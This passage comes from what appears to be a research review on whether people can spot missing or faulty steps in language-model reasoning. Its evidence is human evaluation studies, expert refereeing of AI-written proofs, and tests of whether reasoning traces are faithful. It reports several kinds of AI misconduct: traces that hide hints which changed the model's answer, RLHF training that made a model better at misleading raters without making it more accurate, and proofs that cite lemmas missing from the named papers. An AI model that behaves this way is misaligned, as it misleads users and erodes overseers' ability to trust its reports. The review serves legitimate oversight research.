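The most interesting result for omitted inferences is in the middle column. People who partly knew how to solve a problem were right 61.7% of the time with the trace but only 51.8% of the time with its summary. They may have known enough to follow the summary but not enough to notice or fill in the steps it left out. This is a guess, because the summary also differed from the trace in length and wording, and different people saw the two. It would be easy to test by showing people the same summary with and without the missing steps.

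### Explanations that people called helpful

After giving each verdict, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, 72% of the two-sided ones, 64% of the summaries and 57% of the traces. This order is nearly the reverse of how well each format could show how the model reached its answer. Although the one-sided arguments were the most plausible explanations, they came from a different model that saw only the problem and the answer, so they could not report how R1 had reached that answer.

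The paper's percentages for the trace can be turned back into counts, which are striking:

| | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Participant called the trace helpful | 8 of 51 (16%) | 7 of 62 (11%) |
| Participant called the trace unhelpful | 38 of 49 (78%) | 18 of 38 (47%) |

When people found the trace helpful, they accepted almost every answer. But they rated helpfulness after giving their verdict, and someone who has just rejected an answer is unlikely to call the reasoning behind it helpful, so this result doesn't show that feeling helped stops people from noticing errors. People called the trace helpful for 62 of the 100 correct answers and 51 of the 100 wrong ones. It is safer to conclude from these figures that a company that collected only helpfulness ratings would learn very little about which traces led to wrong answers.

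### Finding a wrong step in six formats

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, used easier problems and asked people to find the faulty step. Their 50 participants were students whom they recruited in class. The problems were school arithmetic, logic and language puzzles, and questions that require combining facts from several passages. For each one, the researchers had GPT-5 produce a correct solution in six formats:

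- a direct answer, with no request for reasoning;
- plain step-by-step text;
- several separate attempts and a majority vote;
- a plan followed by its execution ("plan-and-solve");
- a series of smaller questions that build up to the answer ("least-to-most");
- a general template for that type of problem, applied to the case at hand ("buffer of thoughts").

The researchers then planted a single error in some of the solutions, producing 42 flawed ones. Every planted error was either a wrong calculation or a wrong premise, so none of the solutions had a step deliberately removed. Participants named the step that contained an error, said there was no error, or said they could not tell. The counts in the middle column exclude people who flagged a solution but could not name a step.

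| Format | Flawed solutions flagged | Right step named | Sound solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) |
| Several attempts and a vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) |
| Plan-and-solve | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) |
| Least-to-most | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |
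| Buffer of thoughts | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) |

Participants flagged 163 of the 173 flawed solutions they saw (94%) and 14% of the sound ones. They did far better than people did on the entrance exam problems, probably for at least three reasons. Most students can do school arithmetic themselves. A wrong calculation is also visible on the page. And each participant saw the same problem in all six formats, some flawed and some sound, so a solution that disagreed with the others would have stood out. A chatbot user normally gets one explanation and has nothing to compare it with.

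The formats differed most in how well people could locate the error. With plain step-by-step text, nearly everyone who named a step named the right one, compared with just over half for plan-and-solve. The gap is hard to attribute to chance, even with so few judgments. This may be because a plan and its execution go through the same reasoning twice, and people name the place where an error shows up instead of where it started.

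Lim and colleagues also emphasize that the formats people liked best led to more false alarms. Plan-and-solve was the most popular format, with 13 of 50 votes against 11 for plain text. But it had 5 false alarms in 26 judgments and plain text had 2 in 26, a difference too small to support much of a conclusion.

Participants who named a step also had to choose what was wrong with it from a list. One option was "missing reasoning step", which was never the right answer. Among those who found the right step, only 43 of 109 also identified the type of error, and for plan-and-solve none of the 12 did. People can evidently sense that a step is bad without being able to say why. An experiment on omitted inferences should therefore ask raters to supply what is missing, because a label chosen from a list could badly understate or overstate what they noticed. Knowing how many participants chose "missing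 reasoning step" would also have been useful, because it would show how often people see a gap when the real problem is a wrong number.

In another part of the study, participants read sound solutions and said which step introduced an important supporting fact, rule or verification, which is close to asking where the warrant is. Their agreement was only 0.07 for plain step-by-step text and at most 0.48 for any format, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The question has no single right answer, so low agreement doesn't mean the participants failed. Still, readers who can't agree on which step provides the support in a sound solution seem poorly equipped to notice when that step is missing.

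### Interactive formats and planted missing steps

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) planted nine types of error, including missing steps, wrong calculations and contradictory steps, in solutions to grade-school word problems. Each of 125 undergraduates judged ten solutions, one with each type of error and one with none, and named the faulty step in any solution they rejected.

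One group saw plain step-by-step text. The other three saw the same reasoning in interactive form:

- steps that appeared one at a time with the key numbers highlighted;
- lines of simple code with a running list of values;
- a graph in which arrows led from the given numbers through intermediate results to the answer.

All three interactive forms also kept the problem in view, summarized its key numbers and gave each quantity its own color.

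| Format | Right verdicts | Right step named | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Nine in ten solutions were flawed, so a participant who rejected all of them unread would have been right 90% of the time, more often than any of the groups. The table doesn't include the share of flawed solutions that participants caught with each format, but its figures are enough to calculate a range. The share was between 71% (if everyone accepted the sound solution) and 82% (if nobody did) with plain text, and between 84% and 95% with the graph. These ranges don't overlap, so people who saw the graph caught more of the flawed solutions.

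It is less clear whether they were also better at telling flawed solutions from sound ones. Each participant judged only one sound solution, giving about 31 such judgments per format, and a display that merely made people more suspicious would also have raised the number of correct verdicts. The figures for naming the right step are better evidence, because the solutions had four to seven steps and suspicion alone would rarely have picked out the right one. On this measure, scores were 19 points higher with the graph than with plain text.

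The paper's results call for some caution because it gives exactly the same test statistic for right verdicts, for naming the right step and for time, which can hardly be correct for three different measurements. The separate comparisons between plain text and each interactive format have their own statistics, and they favor the interactive formats on both verdicts and steps, but the differences in time were not significant. Because the three interactive formats shared several features, the experiment also can't separate the benefit of the graph from that of other features, such as keeping the problem in view.

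The formats did not differ significantly for missing steps or for any of the other eight error types. With about 31 judgments per format on each type, only a very large difference would have been detectable.

These omissions were also probably the easiest kind to catch. One of the problems asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. A solution with a missing step might convert the sides to 5 feet and 10 feet but never multiply them. An undergraduate who works out the area gets 50 and sees that the solution is unfinished. Leaving out the square-root rule in the argument about 221 changes none of the numbers on the page, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal the omission.

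A graph would probably help more with the first kind of omission than with the second. If a number has no arrow leading to it, the reader can see that its source is missing. But a graph of the argument about 221 would have five arrows, from the five divisions to the conclusion, and would look the same as the graph for 127. The arrows show the statements the conclusion uses, which Toulmin would call the grounds, but not the warrant.

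The same limit applies to the format in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026). The model has to write each step as a self-contained unit with its goal, premises and intermediate result, and mark which earlier steps each premise came from. Users can click on a statement to highlight everything it depends on. This should make it easier to check a long solution piece by piece, and users found the format more useful and easier to use than ordinary step-by-step text. Those are perceptions, though, and in the six-format study, participants' opinions about which formats helped them matched their performance poorly. Adding a field for the model to state why the premises are enough would be a small change, and would give readers a warrant to test.

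### Whether raters can check the answer themselves

Hit rates in these experiments range from 42% for entrance exam problems with a one-sided argument to 94% for planted errors in easier problems. Much of the variation probably comes from whether the raters could have solved the problems without help. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) argues that explanations help people make better decisions only when people can use them to verify the answer. For example, someone who has never learned integration by parts can't verify a step that uses it, however clearly the model writes it out.

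The comparison is rough because the studies also differed in the kind of flaw, the share of flawed items and what participants had to do. If it holds, the ability to do the task matters more than the format of the explanation. In the entrance exam study, the best format raised accuracy by about 7 points over the answer alone. With no explanation, people who said they knew the solution were right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for everyone else.

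### Sources, inconsistencies and length

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied what makes people rely on a model's answers to general-knowledge questions. According to a summary by Palod and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources and inconsistencies made them rely less on incorrect ones. Readers can see an inconsistency on the page, as with the contradictions in Glenberg's experiments, and they can check a source. An omitted inference gives them nothing to see and no source to check, so this result gives no reason to expect people to rely less on an answer whose explanation has a gap.

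Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people overestimate a model's accuracy when they see its usual explanations. Longer explanations also made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. This is consistent with the effect of irrelevant neuroscience on people's ratings.

The entrance exam study allows a loose check on the effect of length, because its traces were much longer than its summaries. People accepted 64.5% of answers with the trace and 58.5% with the summary. Most of the extra acceptance went to correct answers, so the additional text was not just padding. People also accepted 66% of answers with the one-sided argument, which was limited to 250 words. This shows that a short text can be just as persuasive if its only purpose is to defend the answer.

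Filling in omitted inferences makes an explanation longer. If longer explanations raise confidence regardless of their content, readers may trust a padded explanation as much as a complete one. An experiment that tests whether restoring a missing step helps raters should therefore also include a version with an irrelevant sentence of the same length in place of that step.

### False explanations and training on approval

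Two studies from 2024 looked at misleading explanations, but neither tested omitted steps. One of them, *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024), asked people how much they trusted responses with genuine or unfaithful explanations. Palod and colleagues report that people who saw one response at a time trusted both kinds equally. The quality of the explanation affected trust only when people could compare responses side by side.

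That is consistent with the experiments in which people compared good explanations with circular ones. Comparison may help because readers can see from the second explanation what the first could have included. But it would only help people notice an omitted inference if at least one of the responses included it. Two explanations that both stop at 11 would make each other look complete. The study also measured trust, not whether people noticed anything wrong.

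The other study concerns how models learn to write convincing explanations. Developers commonly train models by having people rate or compare responses, then making the highly rated kinds more likely. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes per item to judge a model's output from before and after such training. The model answered questions about long reading passages and attempted programming problems. The training made it better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong output rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems (these figures are probably percentage points).

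Those raters were judging whether output was correct, so the result doesn't measure how often they failed to notice a missing inference. But the same process could plausibly lead to more omissions. If raters penalize a false statement more often than a missing step, a model that can't justify a step will get better ratings by omitting the justification than by writing a bad one. The raters in that study were also short of time, and a rater with only a few minutes is more likely to check what is on the page than to work out what is missing.

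## How specialists grade model answers in practice

Specialists also judge model output outside such experiments, as annotators, referees, or colleagues of the people who built the model. They know the subject, usually have more time, and mostly look for flaws that the model made by itself. But nobody knows how many flaws there are, so nobody can calculate a true hit rate. Researchers rely on agreement between specialists instead, counting a step as faulty if two of them independently object to it and as sound if neither does, even though both may have missed the same gap.

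### Flawed solutions with specialists' notes

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, collected five sets of long solutions, with specialists' notes on what is wrong with them. In three of the sets, somebody planted the flaws:

- In 95 problems from mathematics, physics, engineering, computing and finance, GPT-4 added an error to a solution that an expert had written, and the researchers checked and revised the result.
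- For 191 questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GPT-4 drafted an argument for a wrong answer. Specialists, most of them with PhDs, revised most of these drafts, aiming for errors subtle enough to fool a non-specialist with internet access.
- In about half of 648 programming problems, GPT-4 added a bug to the solution. It also wrote arguments for and against each program, and programmers noted what was wrong with the arguments.

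In the other two sets, the models made the errors themselves. In one, clinicians reviewed GPT-4's answers to 319 medical exam questions, most of which it had got wrong. In the other, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote 452 arguments about surgery, American law and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Each model argued for both possible answers to every question, so half of the arguments defended a wrong answer.

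Two or three specialists read each of these 452 arguments and flagged any sentence that seemed illogical, untrue, misleading or otherwise seriously wrong. An omitted inference has no sentence of its own, so a specialist could record it only by flagging a neighbouring sentence, and the published counts do not separate these flags from those for factual errors.

The surgery arguments allow an estimate of how often two specialists miss the same flaw. Of the 2,383 sentences in these arguments, both reviewers flagged 598, only one flagged 479, and neither flagged 1,306. If the reviewers flagged equally often, worked independently and raised no false alarms, each flagged about 838 sentences, and the other reviewer also flagged 71% of those. This suggests that each reviewer catches about 71% of the flaws and that both miss about 8%, or roughly 100 flawed sentences among the 1,306 counted as correct.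 The estimate is too high if some flags were false alarms, and too low if some flaws are hard for everyone to see, as omitted inferences probably are.

### How often one specialist matched the others

Recchia and colleagues also measured how well a specialist's verdicts matched the labels. For surgery they used the majority vote of three clinicians. The last column shows how often the specialist's description of the fault matched the reference description:

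| Material | Flawed items flagged | Sound items flagged | Same fault named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam answers | 44% | 8% | 34% |
| Surgery arguments | 90% | 9% | 85% |
| Law arguments | 82% | 4% | 59% |
| Lojban arguments | 87% | 1% | 87% |
| Computer programs | 98% | 1% | not measured |
| Arguments about programs | 92% | 7% | 60% |

The two sets on mathematics and science have no human baseline. The researchers estimated one by giving a model both the correct and the flawed solution and asking it to find the first error.

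The figures for surgery, law and Lojban are high partly because Recchia and colleagues left out every sentence on which the reviewers had disagreed. In surgery, this was a fifth of all sentences. A gap that one specialist noticed and another didn't would therefore have been excluded from the test.

The specialists clearly beat all five models only on Lojban. On the medical exam answers, almost all the models did better than the clinician. The best of these models date from early 2025, so the comparison is weak evidence of how specialists would do against current ones.

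The result closest to omitted inferences comes from arguments about whether a program worked. When an argument reached the right verdict for bad reasons, the programmers named the reference fault only 26% of the time, compared with 60% when the verdict was wrong. Recchia and colleagues reviewed common failures and found that people and models both often missed subtle errors when the conclusion was right. This is consistent with readers mainly looking for a flaw when the answer seems wrong. However, an argument can have several faults, so two programmers who named different ones could both be right. A model also decided whether two descriptions of a fault matched.

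### Medicine, law and physics

The clinician's hit rate was only 44%, but the questions were unusually hard, since the researchers had picked them mainly because GPT-4 got them wrong. The clinicians could search the internet and took a median of 29 minutes per question, yet each of them agreed with the official answer only 51% to 59% of the time. A rater who doesn't know the right answer may accept a flawed argument because its conclusion seems reasonable, rather than because they overlooked a particular step.

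A warning may have helped one of the clinicians. This person reviewed all 319 answers and learned after the first 149 that the model had done badly on such questions. Their agreement with the model then fell from 69% to 58%, and their agreement with the answer key rose from 46% to 58%. The same warning made no measurable difference to the clinicians who shared the second review. The questions before and after the warning also differed, so this is weak evidence that telling specialists to expect errors makes them more careful.

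In law, the specialist flagged 82% of the flawed sentences but named the same fault as the reference in only 59%. The lawyer therefore gave a different reason for more than a quarter of the correct flags. There were only ten legal questions, and the flawed sentences included false statements of law as well as bad inferences.

These data cannot show how much medical or legal training helps people find missing inferences. Recchia and colleagues compared specialists with models, not with lay readers, and their labels do not separate faulty reasoning from factual error.

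Physicists, at least, seem to agree less about inferences than about other claims. In *HERA* (2026), two experts graded claims by an AI agent that takes measurements on quantum devices. They gave the same grade to 42 of the 74 items that the study classed as inferences (57%) and to 52 of the 71 other items (73%). Chance agreement may explain part of this difference. Corrected for chance, their agreement was low both on the inferences (0.34) and on all the items together (0.38), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

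Those figures leave out items that either expert called unverifiable. The first expert called 51 of the 212 items unverifiable and the second called 24 unverifiable, but they agreed on only 8. The second expert marked 32 of the first expert's 51 as correct. So they often disagreed about whether an item could be checked. When an inference is missing, one reader may supply it and mark the claim correct, while another may decide that the claim can't be checked.

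### Proofs for competitions and courses

Mathematicians have graded larger numbers of model-written proofs. Earlier tests had mostly compared final answers, but *Proof or Bluff* (2025) evaluated 11 reasoning models' full solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and found serious weaknesses. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) later collected more than 5,000 model-written proofs with human verdicts, partly to find out how well a correct final answer predicts a correct proof.

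The poor results on the 2025 Olympiad are now out of date. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), one of the company's models scored 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which is gold-medal level. By 2026, the harder tests used unpublished research problems.

A score also doesn't show whether a proof lost points for a false step or a missing one, and even a grader's comments may not settle this. One problem in *QEDBENCH* (2026) asked models to prove a theorem about minimum spanning trees, which connect every point in a network using links with the smallest possible total weight. Half of the theorem is false, so any complete "proof" of that half must contain a false step or an unbridgeable gap, although nobody planted one. An expert gave Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempt zero points and wrote that it contained made-up facts "or the enumeration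 of cases was not exhaustive".

A missing case is an omission, unlike a made-up fact, which is a wrong step. The expert was sure the proof failed but apparently not sure where. Anyone who knows that a theorem is false can reject its proof without finding the gap.

### First Proof in February 2026

*First Proof* (2026) set ten questions that had come up in mathematicians' own research and whose proofs were not yet public. Scientific American reports that in the organizers' trials, models produced confident proofs for all ten, but only two were correct. A sketch of a proof for the first problem was already online, but the models still failed to fill its gaps.

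OpenAI shared its attempts on 14 February and at first thought its proof for Problem 2 was probably correct. By 20 February, it had changed its mind because of the organizers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. OpenAI did not say who had found the fault or what it was, so the case shows only that a wrong proof can pass its developer's first review. For some problems, OpenAI had also asked the model to expand parts of a proof after experts commented on them. This is a sensible way to repair gaps, but readers of the final text cannot tell how many the experts found.

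Google DeepMind's attempts are better documented. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked mathematicians to judge unaltered proofs from two versions of the company's research agent, Aletheia. The developer ran this evaluation itself, and some of the mathematicians had ties to Google.

For Problem 8, three specialists in symplectic geometry, the relevant field, judged one version's proof correct before the 13 February deadline. A mathematician at Google then had doubts, so the team asked more experts. Five of the seven experts accepted the proof, while one specialist and one mathematician from a neighbouring field considered it incomplete.

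The proof had to smooth a surface made of flat pieces, first near each corner and then along the edges. One reviewer called the extension along the edges the shakiest part. None of the experts said that the argument contained an error, but most found parts of it vague. Feng and colleagues conclude that the experts agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about how much revision a publishable proof may need, much as mathematicians did over "The Gap". That is plausible for the final count, but we still don't know whether the first three specialists had noticed the vague steps before a colleague raised doubts.

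The verdict also depends on how evaluators combine opinions. Feng and colleagues went by the majority and counted Problem 8 as solved. *RMA* (2026) gave each solution to at least three experts and counted it as correct only if all of them judged it correct. It recorded any non-unanimous result as inconclusive, which would include a five-to-two split.

### An assumption that the proof needed

Problem 7 is a clearer example of an unbridgeable gap. One version of Aletheia relied on a claim about the Euler characteristic, which for a solid such as a cube is the number of corners minus edges plus faces. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Swapping every point on the cube's surface with the opposite point moves each corner, edge and face to a different one, so the corners form 4 pairs, the edges 6 and the faces 3. The Euler characteristic is therefore 2 × (4 − 6 + 3), which has to be even.

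Aletheia's proof concluded that the Euler characteristic is even for any space with a symmetry of this kind, but the argument needs the space to be finite in a suitable sense. On the infinite-dimensional sphere, for example, swapping opposite points also moves every point, yet the sphere can be shrunk to a single point within itself, so its Euler characteristic is 1. Feng and colleagues classed the proof as critically flawed because it used the rule without this finiteness assumption and did not justify doing so.

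*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) calls the fault in this proof highly concealed. The proof left a second assumption unstated, that certain groups of symmetries are linear, roughly meaning that matrices can represent them. Not all such groups are linear, but mathematicians conventionally assume they are in this problem. A model checking the proof can easily report this harmless assumption as the flaw, and a human from another field presumably could too.

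### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a more formal test in June 2026. Four AI systems attempted ten new research problems and produced 39 solutions. The organizers recruited 30 specialists, three per problem, from lists the problems' authors suggested. Two or three specialists refereed each solution without knowing which system had written it. The specialists met for two days and could ask each other mathematical questions, but each had to reach their own judgment.

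The referees chose between "essentially flawless", "minor revisions", "major revisions" and "reject". The organizers told referees who were in doubt about an error or gap to imagine that a mathematician in the field had fixed it. If they would trust the fix without checking it, the solution needed only minor revisions. This is a practical test of whether a gap can be filled, and it is stricter than asking whether the missing claim is true.

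At least one system passed, with minor revisions or better, on seven of the ten problems. In total, 17 solutions passed and 22 failed. The editors' summaries of the referee reports allow a rough count of what was mainly wrong with the 22:

| Main fault | Solutions |
|---|---|
| An essential step had no adequate proof, or relied on a citation that did not support it | 10 |
| The solution admitted that it was incomplete | 5 |
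| The solution relied on a false claim or definition, or answered a different question | 7 |

Some solutions had faults of more than one kind, so other readers might classify a few of them differently. Still, unsupported steps were clearly a common reason for failure, and the ten solutions in the first row were not presented as partial. Abouzaid and colleagues noticed across the reports that the systems tended to prove the routine parts in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest steps, sometimes with a phrase such as "standard arguments". Anyone who checks only a sample of the steps may therefore miss the gaps, because most of the steps they pick will be sound.

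Citations hid several of the gaps. Problem 3 is about events that each happen independently with probability p and have weights adding up to 1. The task is to find every p for which, whatever the weights are, the total weight of the events that happen is at least p with probability at least p. With three equal weights and p = 0.4, at least two events must happen for the total to reach 0.4. The chance of that is 35.2%, which is less than the required 40%, so the statement fails for p = 0.4.

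Two systems based their answers for smaller values of p on a pair of lemmas that they attributed to published papers. The referees reported that the papers did not seem to contain either lemma. In one solution, they found a counterexample to the first lemma. In the other, they noted that a slightly weaker version of the first lemma would imply a form of an unproved conjecture. The rest of the second argument appeared correct, so a reader who trusted the citations would have found little to object to.

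In a solution to Problem 4, the system cited a theorem that was almost the same as the statement it had to prove, and the paper it named contained no such theorem. All three referees noticed. The step was circular, much like a restatement of the claim, but it looked like a quotation from an expert.

The fault in one solution to Problem 5 was harder to see. The proof needed a property to hold for every starting point, but it cited a result that guarantees the property only for "almost every" starting point, which allows exceptions with a total probability of zero. This was the key point, according to the solution. All three referees recommended rejection, and the editors thought a non-expert would have had trouble finding the error.

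Specialists who find a gap may still be unable to tell whether it can be filled. One solution to Problem 8 cited two sources for an essential fact, but one covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true, spent a long time considering ways to prove it, and debated whether the solution needed major revisions or should be rejected. A referee also found a step in one solution to Problem 2 unclear, but further analysis showed that it followed immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks.

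These referees were probably about as qualified as graders can be, and they found serious gaps within days. But nobody knows whether they missed any such gaps in the 17 solutions that passed.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the model was given about 4,000 problems. Most of the specialist review came after publication.

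OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which cites Retraction Watch, a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI says it found the problem in an internal audit. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, says instead that experts found it, but doesn't give their names or fields.

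A sign error is a wrong step, so these withdrawals are not evidence about omitted inferences. The company also revised 14 other manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* lists problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations among the reasons for the revisions. A missing hypothesis can leave the same kind of gap as in Aletheia's proof for Problem 7, but the press accounts don't report how many of the 14 manuscripts had a missing hypothesis.

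Outside mathematicians have mostly given general impressions. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the proofs that no computer has checked. About 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them.

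Some manuscripts may be too hard to read for anyone to judge whether a step is missing. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Although he knew the problem well, he never got far enough to say whether the proof worked, so his reaction doesn't count as either detecting or overlooking a missing step.

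The 30 referees in June spent two days together on 39 solutions, about a day and a half of one person's work per solution. At that rate, carefully refereeing all 722 manuscripts in the collection would take about 1,100 working days of specialist time, and each manuscript would need referees from the right field.

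## Tests of whether the stated steps produced the answer

Referees who spend days on a model's proof can work out whether the written steps support the conclusion, but they can't determine from the text alone whether those steps produced it. To test this, researchers change what the model reads or what it has already written, run it again, and check whether the answer changes.

These tests concern stated steps that did not produce the answer and influences that the explanation leaves out, rather than missing inferences. These problems are hard to distinguish in practice, partly because people often label explanations unfaithful because a step is missing.

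### Adding a hint

Suppose a model correctly answers that 221 is not prime. A researcher asks again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks it is prime. The model now answers that 221 is prime, and its reasoning trace lists five divisions without mentioning the professor. If the professor's opinion changed the answer, the trace omits something that influenced it. A reader can still reject this argument by trying 13 as a divisor. But if the hint had pointed to a true answer, the argument might have been sound, and a reader checking it would have found no error.

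Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They biased models with cues such as a pattern in the positions of the answers or a suggestion from an authority figure, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). The cues changed the models' answers, but the explanations didn't mention them.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic later used six types of hint to test reasoning models, which are trained to write long traces, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

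Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights are public:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint. There were 498 questions, from school subjects to graduate-level science.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option.
3. If its answer changes to the hinted option, the researcher counts it as influenced.
4. Another model reads the trace and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

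Five of the hints were text: an expert's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation, an answer key in the question's metadata, the answer an automated grader expected, and an answer obtained through unauthorized access. These five hints influenced 10,276 answers. The sixth hint only reordered the options and rarely worked, so the figures below exclude it.

Young classified the traces in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. In the other, a search for keywords came first, and three other models judged the traces in which it found none. The table gives the share of influenced answers whose traces acknowledged the hint:

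| Model | Keywords, then three judges | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2% | 73.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.2% | 56.9% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.1% | 62.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67.4% | 60.9% |
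| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

The measured rate of acknowledgment depends heavily on the classifier. For the expert's opinion, the keyword method found an acknowledgment in 97% of traces and Claude Sonnet 4 in only 54%. The keyword method would count a trace that mentions the professor but then presents the answer as the result of independent reasoning, while Claude Sonnet 4, the stricter judge, would not. Which figure is more useful depends on the purpose, since a mention of the professor gives the reader at least some warning even if the trace misdescribes the professor's influence.

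How often traces acknowledge a hint also depends on the type of hint. As judged by Claude Sonnet 4, traces acknowledged the answer from unauthorized access 79% of the time but the supposed earlier answer only 36% of the time. Young also describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study and 75% in Young's, the two main studies. To explain the gap, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier test, and that his judge defined acknowledgment more broadly. The results show that traces often omit an influence, but how often depends heavily on the cue and the scoring, so I wouldn't treat any of these percentages as a model's single faithfulness rate.

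Users who see only the final response will learn about the hint much less often than those who see the full trace. In a rougher keyword count, Young found mentions in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so some responses may have contained little explanation.

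### What the hint test can miss

A hint test can detect only the influence that the researcher planted. A trace that mentions the hint may still leave out a habit from training that influenced the answer more. The test also misses hints that reinforce an answer the model would have given anyway, because researchers count only answers that change.

Answers can also change by chance, since models usually generate text with some randomness. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, 2026) collected cases in which a model got a question wrong, then got it right after a hint without mentioning the hint. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B the same questions again without a hint, it got 59% of them right, so many of the changes might have happened anyway. This is less of a worry in Young's study, because his hints pointed to wrong answers and he used settings that minimize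 randomness.

The main dispute is over what it means when a trace doesn't mention a hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, accept that models often leave hints out. In their tests of three small models, at least 80% of the traces for changed answers did not mention the hint. But they argue that any explanation in words must condense a very complicated computation, so a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. "Incomplete" here means that the trace leaves out an influence on the answer, though its argument could still contain every inference the reader needs.

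To test whether such traces affect the answer, Zaman and Srivastava replaced each one with three dots. If the answer changed, the trace had contributed to the original answer. This happened for more than 20% of traces in many settings, and for up to 72% in one setting with a larger model. In many other settings, most answers stayed the same, so the results offer little support for a general defence of traces.

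Zaman and Srivastava also generated many traces for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of a given number would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance with 16 traces was close to 90% for one of the small models and below 50% for the other two. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness comes from traces having too little room to mention everything.

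This is weak evidence. If each trace independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 traces would be about 89% (1 − 0.87¹⁶). A user who reads one trace would still learn about the hint only 13% of the time. The researchers argue that the steady rise counts against faithfulness occurring at random, but a measure of "at least one mention" can't fall as traces are added.

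Their mediation analysis is more convincing. It separates the influence that a hint has through the trace from the influence it has directly. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer a probability of 10% when it sees the original question and its original trace. The researcher then makes two changes, one at a time:

- Adding the hint but keeping the original trace raises the probability to 30%. The direct effect is 20 points.
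- Keeping the original question but inserting the trace that the model wrote after seeing the hint raises it to 50%. The effect through the trace is 40 points.

Zaman and Srivastava found that the professor's opinion had a statistically clear effect on the answers through the trace for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the traces did not mention the professor. The steps therefore helped produce the answers. When the hint was an answer key in the metadata, more of its influence generally bypassed the trace.

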